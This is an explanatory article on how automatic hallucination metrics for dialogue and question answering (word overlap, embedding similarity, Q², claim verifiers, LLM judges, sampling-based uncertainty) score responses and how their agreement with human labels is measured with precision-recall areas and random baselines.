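# How well automatic hallucination metrics agree with human labels in dialogue and question answering

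## Hallucination, human labels and the agreement question

Language models sometimes write fluent sentences that are false about the world or unsupported by the text the model had to rely on, which researchers call hallucination. Finding hallucinations by reading every response is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic metrics, programs that give each response a score or a yes-or-no verdict. They usually judge a metric by running it on responses that people have already labelled and checking how closely its results match the human labels.

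A chatbot called dodecaDialogue was talking with a user about giant pandas. Its background text described the panda as "a conservation reliant vulnerable species", but it replied that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". In *Q²*, Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) judged the reply inconsistent with the background text, since pandas rely on conservation and not on other species. Their metric, also called Q², generated the question "What are they reliant on?" from the reply, found the answer "conservation" in the background text, and gave the question a score of 0, which matches the human judgment.

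Automatic metrics and human labels can disagree about whether an answer is correct. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The dataset's stored answer is "1813". *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) counts the model's answer as correct. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, gives it a score of about 0.15, because only one of its twelve words appears in the stored answer. Many studies treat any answer scoring under 0.3 as a hallucination. ROUGE-L can also make the opposite error. Asked for the number of episodes in a season of *Grey's Anatomy*, a model answered "23 episodes" where the stored answer was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the wrong answer gets a fairly high score.

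### Faithfulness and factual correctness

The Austen answer poses a problem beyond word counting, because it includes a true detail, the author's name, that the stored answer lacks. Whether this matters depends on what "hallucinated" means. A response is *faithful* if a given text supports every claim in it, and *factually correct* if none of its claims is false, whether or not the text mentions them. If the given text is "1813", the Austen answer is not faithful, because "1813" does not support the claim that Jane Austen wrote the book, but it is factually correct, because she did.

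In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) identify this kind of answer, a correct core plus a true addition, as the case where the two criteria give different labels. They write both criteria as formal rules and test them. The criteria can also differ in the opposite direction, when a response repeats a mistake in its source and is therefore faithful but factually wrong.

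One reason to prefer faithfulness is that support in a fixed passage is better defined than truth. In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) assess only whether the given text supports a response, not whether the response is true, because they argue that truth about "the real world" depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs of whoever is judging. Valjakka and colleagues accept this approach for tasks such as summarisation, where the response is meant to convey what the passage says. They object to it for open-domain question answering, where the given text may be a single word or date and nobody expects it to contain everything true that a good answer could mention.

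Even people who agree to judge answers by factual correctness need further rules. Under the guidelines of Valjakka and colleagues, if the question is the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination because the date is false, even though the city is right. "I am not sure" is not a hallucination, since it asserts nothing false. The annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* also marked answers for correctness, but that study counts a refusal to answer as incorrect. The two studies therefore give non-answers opposite labels, and a metric that agrees with one study on them must disagree with the other.

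### What a metric has to work with

The panda reply comes from knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which a system chats with a user while drawing on supplied text. At turn *n*, the system receives the conversation so far, H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁), and a knowledge source, Kₙ = (k₁, …, kⱼ), which is usually a passage or a few facts. Its response must fit the conversation and be supported by some part of Kₙ. The natural criterion is faithfulness to the knowledge source.

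Question-answering datasets more often come with a reference answer, a correct answer supplied with each question and often only a few words long. Reference answers suit dialogue badly because a remark about pandas, for example, has many good replies, and a metric that compares the system's reply with one stored reply will penalise most of them. The stored replies may also be unreliable. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, avoid comparing system replies with the human-written replies in their three dialogue corpora, because earlier analyses had found that more than 60% of those human-written replies contained material the knowledge source did not support.

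A metric that scores an output without a reference answer is *reference-free*. It needs something else to go on, and there are several options:

- Q² uses the knowledge source.
- SelfCheckGPT, as *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes it, draws several samples from the model and measures how consistent they are, at several times the usual cost of generation.
- An LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an output is hallucinated, can fall back on its own knowledge when it has no text to check against.

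Whether a metric is reference-based or reference-free depends on what it receives, so the same formula can be either. ROUGE-L is reference-based when Janiak and colleagues use it to compare an answer with the reference "1813", and reference-free when Dziri and colleagues use it to compare a chatbot's reply with its knowledge source. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, mark the difference in the names of some of their metrics. BertScore measures similarity in meaning to a reference text, and Knowledge-BertScore measures it against the knowledge source. *TRUE*, however, calls metrics like ROUGE-L "reference-based" even though it gives them the source passage as the "reference".

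### How people label: the BEGIN benchmark

The BEGIN dataset, built by Dziri and colleagues, shows in some detail where human labels come from. They trained four dialogue models on each of three corpora of human conversation, making twelve systems. GPT-2 and T5 were general language models, while DoHA and CTRL-Dialog were designed for grounded dialogue. The corpora were Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one speaker uses Wikipedia passages to tell another about a topic; CMU-DoG, a set of conversations about films; and TopicalChat, which covers many topics and draws on Wikipedia, news articles and Reddit. The researchers took at least 1,000 responses from each system, and 12,288 remained after they filtered out toxic ones.

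Annotators saw the knowledge passage, the previous turn of the conversation and the response, and chose one of three categories.

A response is *fully attributable* if the passage supports all the information in it. One T5 response qualified because the passage states both of its claims, that a singer grew up in Compton, California, and that the singer began a music career as a teenager.

*Not attributable* means that the response contains some information that cannot be verified from the passage, even if that information is true. The category includes contradictions and off-topic remarks. In a pilot, the researchers tried to separate these from ordinary unsupported claims but found the boundaries too hard to define. One DoHA response stated that Pokémon first appeared on television in 1952 and that Ringo Starr created it, while the passage mentions Starr as a narrator of *Thomas the Tank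 Engine*.

A response is *Generic* if it is too bland to convey any new information, such as "I don't know about that". Dziri and colleagues wanted this category because admitting ignorance is better than making things up, and they thought a metric should not treat the two alike.

Before the main round, annotators labelled two practice batches of about 100 examples each, and the researchers graded both by hand and explained mistakes. Three annotators then labelled every response. The researchers used the majority label and dropped responses on which all three disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.7, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. That is good for a judgement of this kind, but careful annotators still disagreed on a fair number of responses. The paper also reports a precision of over 95% for human annotations against the majority label,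 which is probably inflated because the annotators' own votes determine that label.

The final shares were 70.1% not attributable, 23.5% fully attributable and 6.4% generic. The 70.1% figure applies only to these twelve systems. CTRL-Dialog, designed to discourage unsupported statements, produced them in only 30.8% of its responses.

Under BEGIN's instructions, personal stories and opinions make a response unsupported. Honovich and colleagues treat opinions differently. In one of their examples, a chatbot said that purple was its favourite colour and that it lies between red and blue, but the source contained only the second claim. They call the response faithful because a source can't be expected to support a statement of taste. Q² generated the question "What is purple?", extracted the answer "my favorite color" from the response, and penalized the response for the mismatch with the source.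 Honovich and colleagues count this as an error by the metric, but an annotator following BEGIN's instructions would probably also have marked the response as unsupported.

### Reducing three categories to two

Most ways of scoring a metric need a yes-or-no label, so anyone who uses BEGIN has to decide how to handle the generic responses. Kulkarni and colleagues leave them out. *TRUE* includes an earlier, smaller release of BEGIN with five labels, and treats every response sentence that the source does not support as inconsistent. It therefore gives "I don't know about that" the same label as the invented history of Pokémon.

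Based on BEGIN's published shares, 74.9% of responses are hallucinated if generic responses are excluded, and 76.5% if they are counted as hallucinated. The choice barely changes the proportion, but it changes what is being tested. Dziri and colleagues found that Q² could not distinguish generic responses from unattributable ones, and that word-overlap metrics tended to score generic responses even lower than unattributable ones. Counting generic responses as hallucinated treats this confusion as correct, while excluding them hides it. The category was there to check whether a metric can distinguish an admission of ignorance from a fabrication, and neither choice checks this.

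### Counting agreements and errors

With two classes, each response falls into one of four cells. Here, "hallucinated" is the positive class, the one the metric is meant to detect. The counts below come from a test of Q² on about 600 dialogue responses, half of which people had labelled inconsistent with their source. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages that Honovich and colleagues report.

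| | People: hallucinated | People: not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Metric flags the response** | True positive: about 260 | False positive: about 96 |
| **Metric passes the response** | False negative: about 40 | True negative: about 204 |

The panda reply is a true positive. For ROUGE-L, the Austen answer is a false positive and the wrong episode count is a false negative. A bare "1813" would have been a true negative.

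*Precision* is the share of flagged responses that people also labelled hallucinated, here 260 out of 356, or 73%. *Recall* is the share of hallucinated responses that the metric flagged, here 260 out of 300, or about 87%. Improving one can worsen the other. For example, if a metric flags everything, recall is 100% but precision falls to the share of hallucinated responses in the data, which is one half here.

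These numbers depend on two choices. The first is the threshold. Q² produces a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers flagged every response that scored 0.5 or less, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. The second is which class counts as positive. If the task is to detect consistent responses, the same classifications give a precision of 83.5% and a recall of 67.9%.

### Why agreement matters

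Researchers measure agreement with human labels because they then use the metric in place of people. *TRUE* lists the main uses as evaluating new models faster, filtering out bad responses, and improving training data. A filter has to be right about individual responses, so *TRUE* measures how well metrics classify single examples, not only whether they rank systems correctly.

In question answering, the substitution often happens one step earlier, when researchers label the answers they will use to test a new hallucination detector. Many do this by automatically comparing each answer with the reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues list studies that count an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L score passes 0.3, and others that use 0.5. If the automatic label for the Austen answer is wrong, any detector that was right about that answer is marked wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*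 (2026) points out that methods using a language model as the judge inherit that model's failings, so they need calibration against human judgement before anyone can trust them.

AI companies also use automatic graders in place of human labels. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a language model with web access that graded the factual claims in ChatGPT's responses. Before using it, OpenAI had people check claims independently, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. With this grader, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate 65% lower than its earlier model o3. This rate is the share of factual claims that contain an error, but other published "hallucination rates" can measure something else, such as how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

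The 75% agreement figure is hard to interpret by itself. If people had judged three quarters of the claims to be true, a grader that called every claim true would also have agreed with them 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. This may well be right, since human labels contain mistakes. If so, the agreement figure partly reflects the people's errors, and the evidence for the grader comes from the inspection.

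## How the automatic metrics score a response

Two metrics can agree with people equally often and still make different mistakes, because they compare different things. A small invented example shows how. Suppose a dialogue system has this sentence as its knowledge source:

> Velling Bridge opened in 1932 and carries trains between Norwick and Saltby.

A user asks about the bridge, and the system replies:

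> Velling Bridge opened in 1952 and carries trains.

The source supports everything in the reply except the year. If the source is right, the reply is both unfaithful and factually incorrect, so an annotator should label it hallucinated under both criteria.

### Word overlap

Knowledge-F1 counts the words that a response shares with its source. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), a study of dialogue systems that look up Wikipedia passages, introduced the metric to show whether a system had used the relevant knowledge.

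The reply about the bridge has eight words, the source has twelve, and seven words match. Precision here is the share of the reply's words that match the source, 7/8 or 0.875. Recall is the share of the source's words that match the reply, 7/12 or 0.583. (They share their names with the measures for judging a metric, but they count words within one response, not responses within a dataset.) F1 combines the two:

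F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.70

With the correct year, the reply would score 0.80. A faithful reply with different wording, "Its opening year was 1932", shares only one word with the source and scores 0.12, so any threshold that rejects the reply with the wrong year also rejects this correct one. Replies written by people also score low. On a scale of 0 to 100, they averaged 35.9 in Wizard of Wikipedia and 5.2 in the film conversations of CMU-DoG, while a word-for-word copy of the source scores 100.

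ROUGE-L also gives the bridge reply 0.70, because the seven shared words come in the same order in both sentences. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts shared runs of one to four words. The wrong year in the middle of the reply breaks up most of the longer runs, so only one of the five four-word runs matches. The four precisions, each the fraction of runs of one length that match, have a geometric mean of 0.50, and a penalty for being shorter than the source lowers the score to about 0.30.

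All three metrics output a score between 0 and 1. The score is a rough proxy for faithfulness when the response is compared with the knowledge source, and for correctness when it is compared with a reference answer. Kulkarni and colleagues use ROUGE-L and SacreBLEU (a standardised version of BLEU) to compare responses with reference answers, and Knowledge-F1 to compare them with the source.

### Similarity of embeddings

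Word matching fails on paraphrases. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars", which means nearly the same thing as the reference. BERTScore measures how similar tokens (words or pieces of words) are instead of requiring exact matches. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which depends on the surrounding sentence. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

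With source tokens x₁ … xₖ and response tokens y₁ … yₘ, the calculation is:

- precision = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ), which matches each response token to its most similar source token and averages the similarities
- recall = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ), which does the same for each source token

The final score is again F1. Knowledge-BERTScore is this calculation with the knowledge source as the comparison text. (Both BEGIN and FaithDial describe BERTScore as comparing embeddings of whole sentences, but the original method works token by token.)

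In the bridge reply, the best match for "1952" is probably "1932", another year in the same position. Suppose their similarity is 0.9 and the seven shared words match perfectly. Precision is then 7.9/8, or 0.99, against 0.875 for exact word matching. The tolerance that helps with "imported" and "foreign" also gives a wrong year nearly full credit. Zhang and colleagues offer an option that gives rare words more weight, which could make the year count for more, but "1952" would still be scored as similar to "1932".

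Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so the researchers also provide a rescaled version. They average the score over a million pairs of unrelated sentences to get a baseline b, then convert each score R to (R − b)/(1 − b). This makes the scores easier to read without changing how the responses rank.

Dziri and colleagues include two related metrics in their BEGIN tests, neither of which checks individual facts. BARTScore is the average log-likelihood that the language model BART assigns to one text given another. BLEURT is a model trained on human ratings of how well one sentence conveys the meaning of another.

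### UniEval's yes-or-no questions

UniEval is a language model that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text. For consistency, the question is "Is this claim consistent with the document?" The score is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two answers:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

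If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1 and "No" 0.4, the score is 0.2. For a longer text, UniEval scores each sentence and averages the results.

Zhong and colleagues had no large set of human ratings to train on, so they made their own examples from news articles. They used reference summaries as consistent text and made inconsistent versions by swapping in antonyms, changing numbers, replacing names or cutting parts of sentences. In one example, they negated a verb, changing a summary that said a judge had rejected a request to say the judge "wasn't" the one who rejected it. Changing 1932 to 1952 is the same kind of edit, so the consistency evaluator ought to give the bridge reply a lower score. But its consistent training examples were news summaries, which rarely contain the greetings, questions and opinions that may appear in a chatbot's reply.

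UniEval also has a groundedness evaluator for dialogue, which answers the question "Does this response use knowledge from the fact?" Its positive training examples were paraphrased sentences from the right knowledge source, and its negative examples were sentences from other sources. The bridge reply clearly uses its source, even though it gets the year wrong, so "Yes" would be a reasonable answer. Kulkarni and colleagues say this evaluator measures faithfulness, but it was trained to recognise whether a response draws on the right source, not whether the details are right.

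### Q² step by step

Q² checks details one at a time, using several models in sequence. Honovich and colleagues describe the following procedure. The example applies it to the bridge reply, using plausible questions.

1. **Select spans.** A language-processing tool marks the names and noun phrases in the response: "Velling Bridge", "1952" and "trains".
2. **Generate questions.** For each span, a T5 model writes up to five questions that the span should answer. For "1952", it might write "When did Velling Bridge open?"
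3. **Filter the questions.** A question-answering model answers each question from the response itself. If the answer differs from the original span, Q² drops the question. It also drops questions with "I" or "you" as the subject, or with "my" or "your", because these usually concern opinions or personal remarks. Q² keeps the best remaining question for each span.
4. **Answer from the source.** The same question-answering model looks for an answer in the knowledge source. Here it finds "1932". It can also return no answer, which is the right result when the response has invented something the source never mentions.
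5. **Compare the answers.** Identical answers score 1, and a missing answer scores 0. Otherwise an entailment model compares the question plus the source's answer with the question plus the response's answer. Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and a neutral result scores the word overlap between the answers.
6. **Average the scores** over all the questions.

The entailment model handles answers that differ only in wording. For example, the answers "Los Angeles" from the source and "LA" from the response share no words, but the model can identify them as the same place. A simpler version, which Kulkarni and colleagues call Q² token F1, compares all answers by word overlap and would score this pair 0.

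In the bridge example, suppose the other two questions are "What carries trains?" and "What does Velling Bridge carry?" The source and the reply give the same answers to both, so the three scores are 1, 0 and 1, and the average is 0.67. Honovich and colleagues flagged responses that scored 0.5 or less, so this reply would pass even though Q² detected the mistake. FaithDial reports a surprisingly high Q² score for one of its systems and suggests that the metric may not handle partly hallucinated responses well.

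The result also depends on how the questions are worded. If the question for "Velling Bridge" is "What opened in 1952?", it repeats the reply's mistake, and the source may contain no answer. If so, the average falls to 0.33 and Q² flags the reply. Such questions can occur in practice. Honovich and colleagues give the example of "What is very acidic?", generated from a response saying that coffee "is very acidic" when the source said "slightly acidic".

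If no question survives the filter, Q² runs the entailment model on the whole response and the knowledge source, scoring entailment as 1, a neutral result as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. The paper is inconsistent about the order of the two texts, which matters because entailment is not symmetric. Researchers often test this fallback alone as a simple faithfulness metric for comparison.

### The FaithDial Critic

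An ordinary entailment model learns from pairs of short statements, which look little like dialogue. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a classifier, called the Critic, on conversations. The Critic takes the knowledge source and a response, and labels the response faithful or hallucinated.

The training data came from Wizard of Wikipedia, whose human speakers often ignored the passages they were given. In one conversation, the speaker with a passage about surfing wrote, "I absolutely love to surf". Paid workers rewrote such replies to fit the passage, in the voice of a chatbot. In the new version, the chatbot said that a bot cannot surf and gave a fact about surfers from the passage. The workers had to paraphrase the passage rather than copy from it, and admit when it did not answer the user's question.

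The researchers built the Critic by training RoBERTa-large, a language model of moderate size, on 34,000 replies. The hallucinated examples are 14,000 of the original replies. The 20,000 faithful examples are rewritten replies and originals that were already faithful.

This is a sensible way to get realistic hallucinations, but the two classes differ in more than faithfulness. Many of the faithful examples sound like a careful chatbot, while the hallucinated ones come from people chatting, often about themselves, so a classifier can partly separate them by style. The bridge reply is harder to classify because it sounds like a faithful reply and has only one wrong digit. The Critic may also have an advantage on BEGIN, because part of that benchmark is built on Wizard of Wikipedia too.

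### Claim verifiers

A claim verifier checks each statement in a response against one or more documents. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a family of small verifiers and argues that large language models are too expensive for this task. In one dataset, biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each fact against five documents took 130 to 205 model calls. MiniCheck instead checks a whole sentence at once, and the paper reports that it costs 1/400 as much as GPT-4.

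To make this work, they needed training examples in which one unsupported fact makes a whole sentence unsupported. They had GPT-4 write them. Take the true claim "Velling Bridge opened in 1932 and carries trains". For the opening year, GPT-4 might write two sentences that support it only together:

- Saltby station opened in 1930.
- Velling Bridge opened two years after Saltby station.

GPT-4 then writes a document that contains both sentences and supports the claim. Removing either sentence leaves a very similar document that no longer supports the year, and therefore the claim. A second method starts from real documents, summarises parts of them, and removes sentences one at a time to see which facts lose their support. The developers combined 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, treating the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" as unsupported.

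MiniCheck scores each sentence against each document and counts the sentence as supported if any of its scores is above 0.5. The correct label for the bridge reply is "unsupported", because one unsupported fact makes the whole sentence unsupported. Q² can detect the same mistake and still pass the reply, because it averages scores across its questions.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) apply an equally strict rule to longer responses, counting a response as supported only if every claim in it is supported. They also explain that when a document is too long for a verifier, the software splits it into chunks, about 500 tokens each for one MiniCheck model, and accepts a claim if any single chunk supports it. A true claim that depends on both the station's date and the bridge's can therefore fail if the dates are in different chunks. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a later and larger model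 in the series, does not need documents split at that length.

A verifier checks whether a response is faithful to the documents supplied with it. When those documents come from a search engine, researchers may treat the result as a test of factual correctness, but the result then also depends on whether the search found the right pages.

### LLM judges and the five-option prompt

An LLM judge needs no training for the task, only instructions, and its criterion depends on how people word them. Kulkarni and colleagues adapted their prompt from a public library of evaluation templates. For BEGIN, it contains the knowledge source, the conversation so far and the response. It tells the judge to ignore differences of style, reason step by step and choose one of five options:

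| Option | Meaning | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| A | The response contains part of the source's information and fits the conversation | Not hallucinated |
| B | The response contains the source's information and more, and fits the conversation | Hallucinated |
| C | The response contains all the same details as the source and fits the conversation | Not hallucinated |
| D | The response disagrees with the source or does not fit the conversation | Hallucinated |
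| E | The response differs from the source in ways that do not affect factuality | Not hallucinated |

The bridge reply should get D because its year is wrong. With the year corrected, it should get A, since it leaves out the two towns. If it also said that the bridge is made of steel, it should get B whether or not that is true, because the test is faithfulness to the source, as on BEGIN. Under option D, though, a reply that the source fully supports can still count as hallucinated if it contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

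Kulkarni and colleagues call this judge "GPT-4" throughout their results, but according to their appendix it was gpt-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The results should therefore not be read as a test of the full GPT-4.

The prompt also differs between datasets. For TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the prompt includes a list of correct answers, which makes the judge reference-based. The paper presents this as a test of factual correctness, but option B still counts as hallucinated. Under the same rule, the *Pride and Prejudice* answer would fail for naming the author.

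For FaithDial, the prompt includes the knowledge source and an expert's reply, and the options compare the response with that reply. A response could include an extra fact from the source and still fit option B. For HaluEval, a benchmark of responses written by ChatGPT, the researchers used the benchmark developers' templates. The "GPT-4" label in their results therefore covers several different tests.

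Other researchers give the judge a smaller role. In *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a program first checks whether the response to a trivia question contains an accepted answer. If it finds no match, the response goes to a judge, the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The possible labels are truthful, hallucinated and refusal.

### Samples and probabilities

Some metrics use neither a source nor a reference answer. They measure the model's confidence, on the theory that a model with good information about a topic will give much the same answer each time it is asked.

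*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) generates a main response and then 20 more to the same prompt, with extra randomness. In one version of the metric, a language model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports a given sentence of the main response. "Yes" scores 0, "No" scores 1, and any other answer scores 0.5. The average is the sentence's hallucination score.

Suppose someone asks a model when Velling Bridge opened and gives it no source. The model's main answer is 1952. Of the 20 sampled answers, 12 give 1932, six give 1952 and two give 1940. Fourteen samples do not support the main answer, so it scores 14/20, or 0.70. If the main answer were 1932, it would score 0.40. But if the model's training data contained the wrong date, 19 of the samples might give 1952, and the false answer would score only 0.05.

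Manakul and colleagues tried four other ways to compare the response with the samples:

- BERTScore, matching each sentence to the most similar one in each sample.
- Multiple-choice questions about the response, which a model answers from the samples.
- An entailment model, which estimates how likely each sample is to contradict the sentence.
- A simple model of word frequencies in the samples, which gives a high score to unusual words and, unlike the others, has no upper limit of 1.

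*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a variant of the word-frequency method that counts words with very similar embeddings together, so that a synonym is not mistaken for a rare word.

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers vary in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further, usually with ten samples per question. An entailment model or language model first groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then:

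entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The bridge answers fall into groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.90 with natural logarithms. If all the answers agreed, it would be 0. This version is used when only a model's text is available; the full version weights answers by their probabilities. Both versions give one score per question, so the answers 1932 and 1952 both get 0.90 here, whereas SelfCheckGPT gives them different scores.

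Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put the two in separate groups and predicted a confabulation.

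*Perplexity* needs only one response, but it requires access to the probability that the model gave each token. It is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens. If each word of the bridge reply is one token, and the model gave the year a probability of 0.1 and every other word 0.9, the perplexity is 1.46. If the year also had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be 1.11. As in Q², averaging hides much of the doubt about one detail, so Manakul and colleagues also tested the largest single value of −log p, which here belongs to the year. A low probability may also reflect a choice of wording, since the model splits probability between alternatives such as "1932" and "the early 1930s".

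None of these metrics directly implements faithfulness or factual correctness. Researchers use the model's uncertainty as a sign that an answer is false.

### Combining scores and labels

Kulkarni and colleagues also built an ensemble from five of their metrics. Combining them takes some care because three produce scores and two produce labels. The table compares the main metrics.

| Metric | Output | Needs, besides the response | Criterion |
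|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-F1 | Score, high if similar | Knowledge source | Rough proxy for faithfulness |
| Knowledge-BERTScore* | Score, high if similar | Knowledge source | Rough proxy for faithfulness |
| UniEval consistency* | Score, high if consistent | Knowledge source | Faithfulness |
| Q² with entailment* | Score, high if consistent | Knowledge source | Faithfulness |
| Critic* | Label | Knowledge source | Faithfulness |
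| MiniCheck | Score, usually cut at 0.5 to give a label | One or more documents | Faithfulness to those documents |
| "GPT-4" judge on BEGIN* | Label | Knowledge source and conversation | Faithfulness, plus fit with the conversation |
| "GPT-4" judge on TruthfulQA | Label | List of correct answers | Factual correctness in aim; true additions can fail |
| SelfCheckGPT | Score, high if inconsistent | More samples from the model | Neither directly |
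| Semantic entropy | Score for the question, high if answers vary | More samples from the model | Neither directly |
| Perplexity | Score, high if the model was unsure | Token probabilities | Neither directly |

\* Part of the ensemble.

The ensemble uses factor analysis of mixed data, which *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) describes as a way of reducing numerical and categorical data to a few numerical dimensions. Applied to the five metrics, it looks for a new variable z, called a factor, that gives each response a number and makes this sum as large as possible:

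Σ r²(z, k) + Σ η²(z, q)

The first sum covers the three scores, and r² is the squared correlation between z and score k. The second sum covers the two labels, and η² is the share of the variation in z that label q accounts for. Each metric adds between 0 and 1 to the total, so a label can count for as much as a score. The analysis can find further factors, each uncorrelated with those before it. Kulkarni and colleagues do not say which factor they use as the ensemble's score.

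This calculation does not use human labels. The first factor captures whatever the five metrics most have in common, which may be hallucination but could also be a shared bias toward responses that copy the source. Its direction is also arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every value of z leaves the sum unchanged. Someone therefore has to decide which end of the scale means "hallucinated".

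## Precision-recall area, weighted F1 and what guessing scores

Researchers usually measure agreement with human labels by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) for metrics that give scores, and by weighted F1 for metrics that give labels. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement, but the score for guessing varies by dataset. On some datasets, a rule that never reads a response scores 0.75 or more on either measure.

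### A precision-recall curve from ten responses

Suppose people have labelled ten responses, five of them as hallucinated, and a metric has scored each one, with high scores meaning "probably hallucinated". (Scores that run the other way, such as Q²'s, can be subtracted from 1.) The table lists the responses from the highest score to the lowest. Each row gives recall and precision with the threshold set just below that response's score, so that the metric flags it and everything above it.

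| Rank | Human label | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallucinated | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Hallucinated | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Not hallucinated | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Hallucinated | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Hallucinated | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Not hallucinated | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Not hallucinated | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 8 | Hallucinated | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 9 | Not hallucinated | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | Not hallucinated | 1.0 | 0.50 |

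Plotting precision against recall gives the curve. There are several ways to compute the area under it. *Average precision* multiplies each step up in recall by the precision at the end of that step:

AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

Recall rises only when a response is hallucinated, so this is the mean of the precisions in those five rows: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.625)/5 = 0.835. The *trapezoid rule* instead joins neighbouring points with straight lines, usually starting from precision 1 at recall 0, and gives 0.816.

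That difference is small, but it grows when many responses share a score, because tied responses make only one point on the curve. Suppose the same metric reported only "flag" for the top five responses and "pass" for the rest. The curve then has two points, precision 0.8 at recall 0.8 and precision 0.5 at recall 1. Average precision is 0.74, while the trapezoid rule gives 0.85. If the metric gave all ten responses the same score, average precision would be 0.50. The trapezoid rule would draw a line from precision 1 down to 0.5 and give 0.75, even though the metric doesn't distinguish between any of the responses. Ties are common in practice. Q², for instance, averages a handful of question scores, many of them exactly 0 or 1.

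Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten popular tools on the output of an immune-cell classifier that gave only yes-or-no labels, and got six different precision-recall areas, from 0.416 to 0.684. Average precision generally gave the lowest values, and joining the points on the curve with straight lines gave the highest. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of thirteen teams came first with some tools and last with others. The scikit-learn library offers both calculations, so readers can't tell which one a study used from the library's name alone. Chen and colleagues advise against straight lines between points and ask researchers to report both the tool and the method.

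### What a random scorer earns

A random scorer gives each response an arbitrary number. At any threshold it flags about the same share of hallucinated responses as of the others, so the flagged group has about the same mix as the whole dataset. Precision therefore stays near the prevalence of hallucinations at every level of recall, and the area under that flat line equals the prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, write this baseline as P/(P + N), where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative cases. It is 0.5 for a balanced dataset and 0.09 when negatives outnumber positives ten to one.

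Prevalence also partly determines the precision-recall curve of a good metric. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that every precision-recall curve ends at recall 1 with precision equal to the prevalence, because the metric flags everything at that point. Precision at the start of the curve can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on what the metric ranks highest.

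In small samples a random scorer does somewhat better than the prevalence. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derived the exact expectation for recommender systems, which rank items for a user. Applied to a full ranking of N responses, m of them hallucinated, their formula becomes

E[AP] = (m − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − m) H_N / (N(N − 1))

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The second term reflects the luck of an early hit: a hallucinated response that lands in first place earns a precision of 1 whatever the prevalence. With ten responses and five hallucinations, the expectation is 0.61, so the score of 0.835 above is less impressive than it looks beside 0.50. With 100 responses, 83 of them hallucinated, it is 0.837 against a prevalence of 0.83, and for datasets of thousands the correction is negligible.

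The baseline also depends on which class a researcher calls positive. Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia and reported areas for both classes. For whole sentences, their random baseline was 0.11 with factual sentences as the positive class and 0.83 with non-factual ones. One word-overlap metric, which compared each biography with other samples from the same model, scored 0.20 and 0.81, above the first baseline and slightly below the second. For sentences that stated a single fact, the baselines were 0.52 and 0.44.

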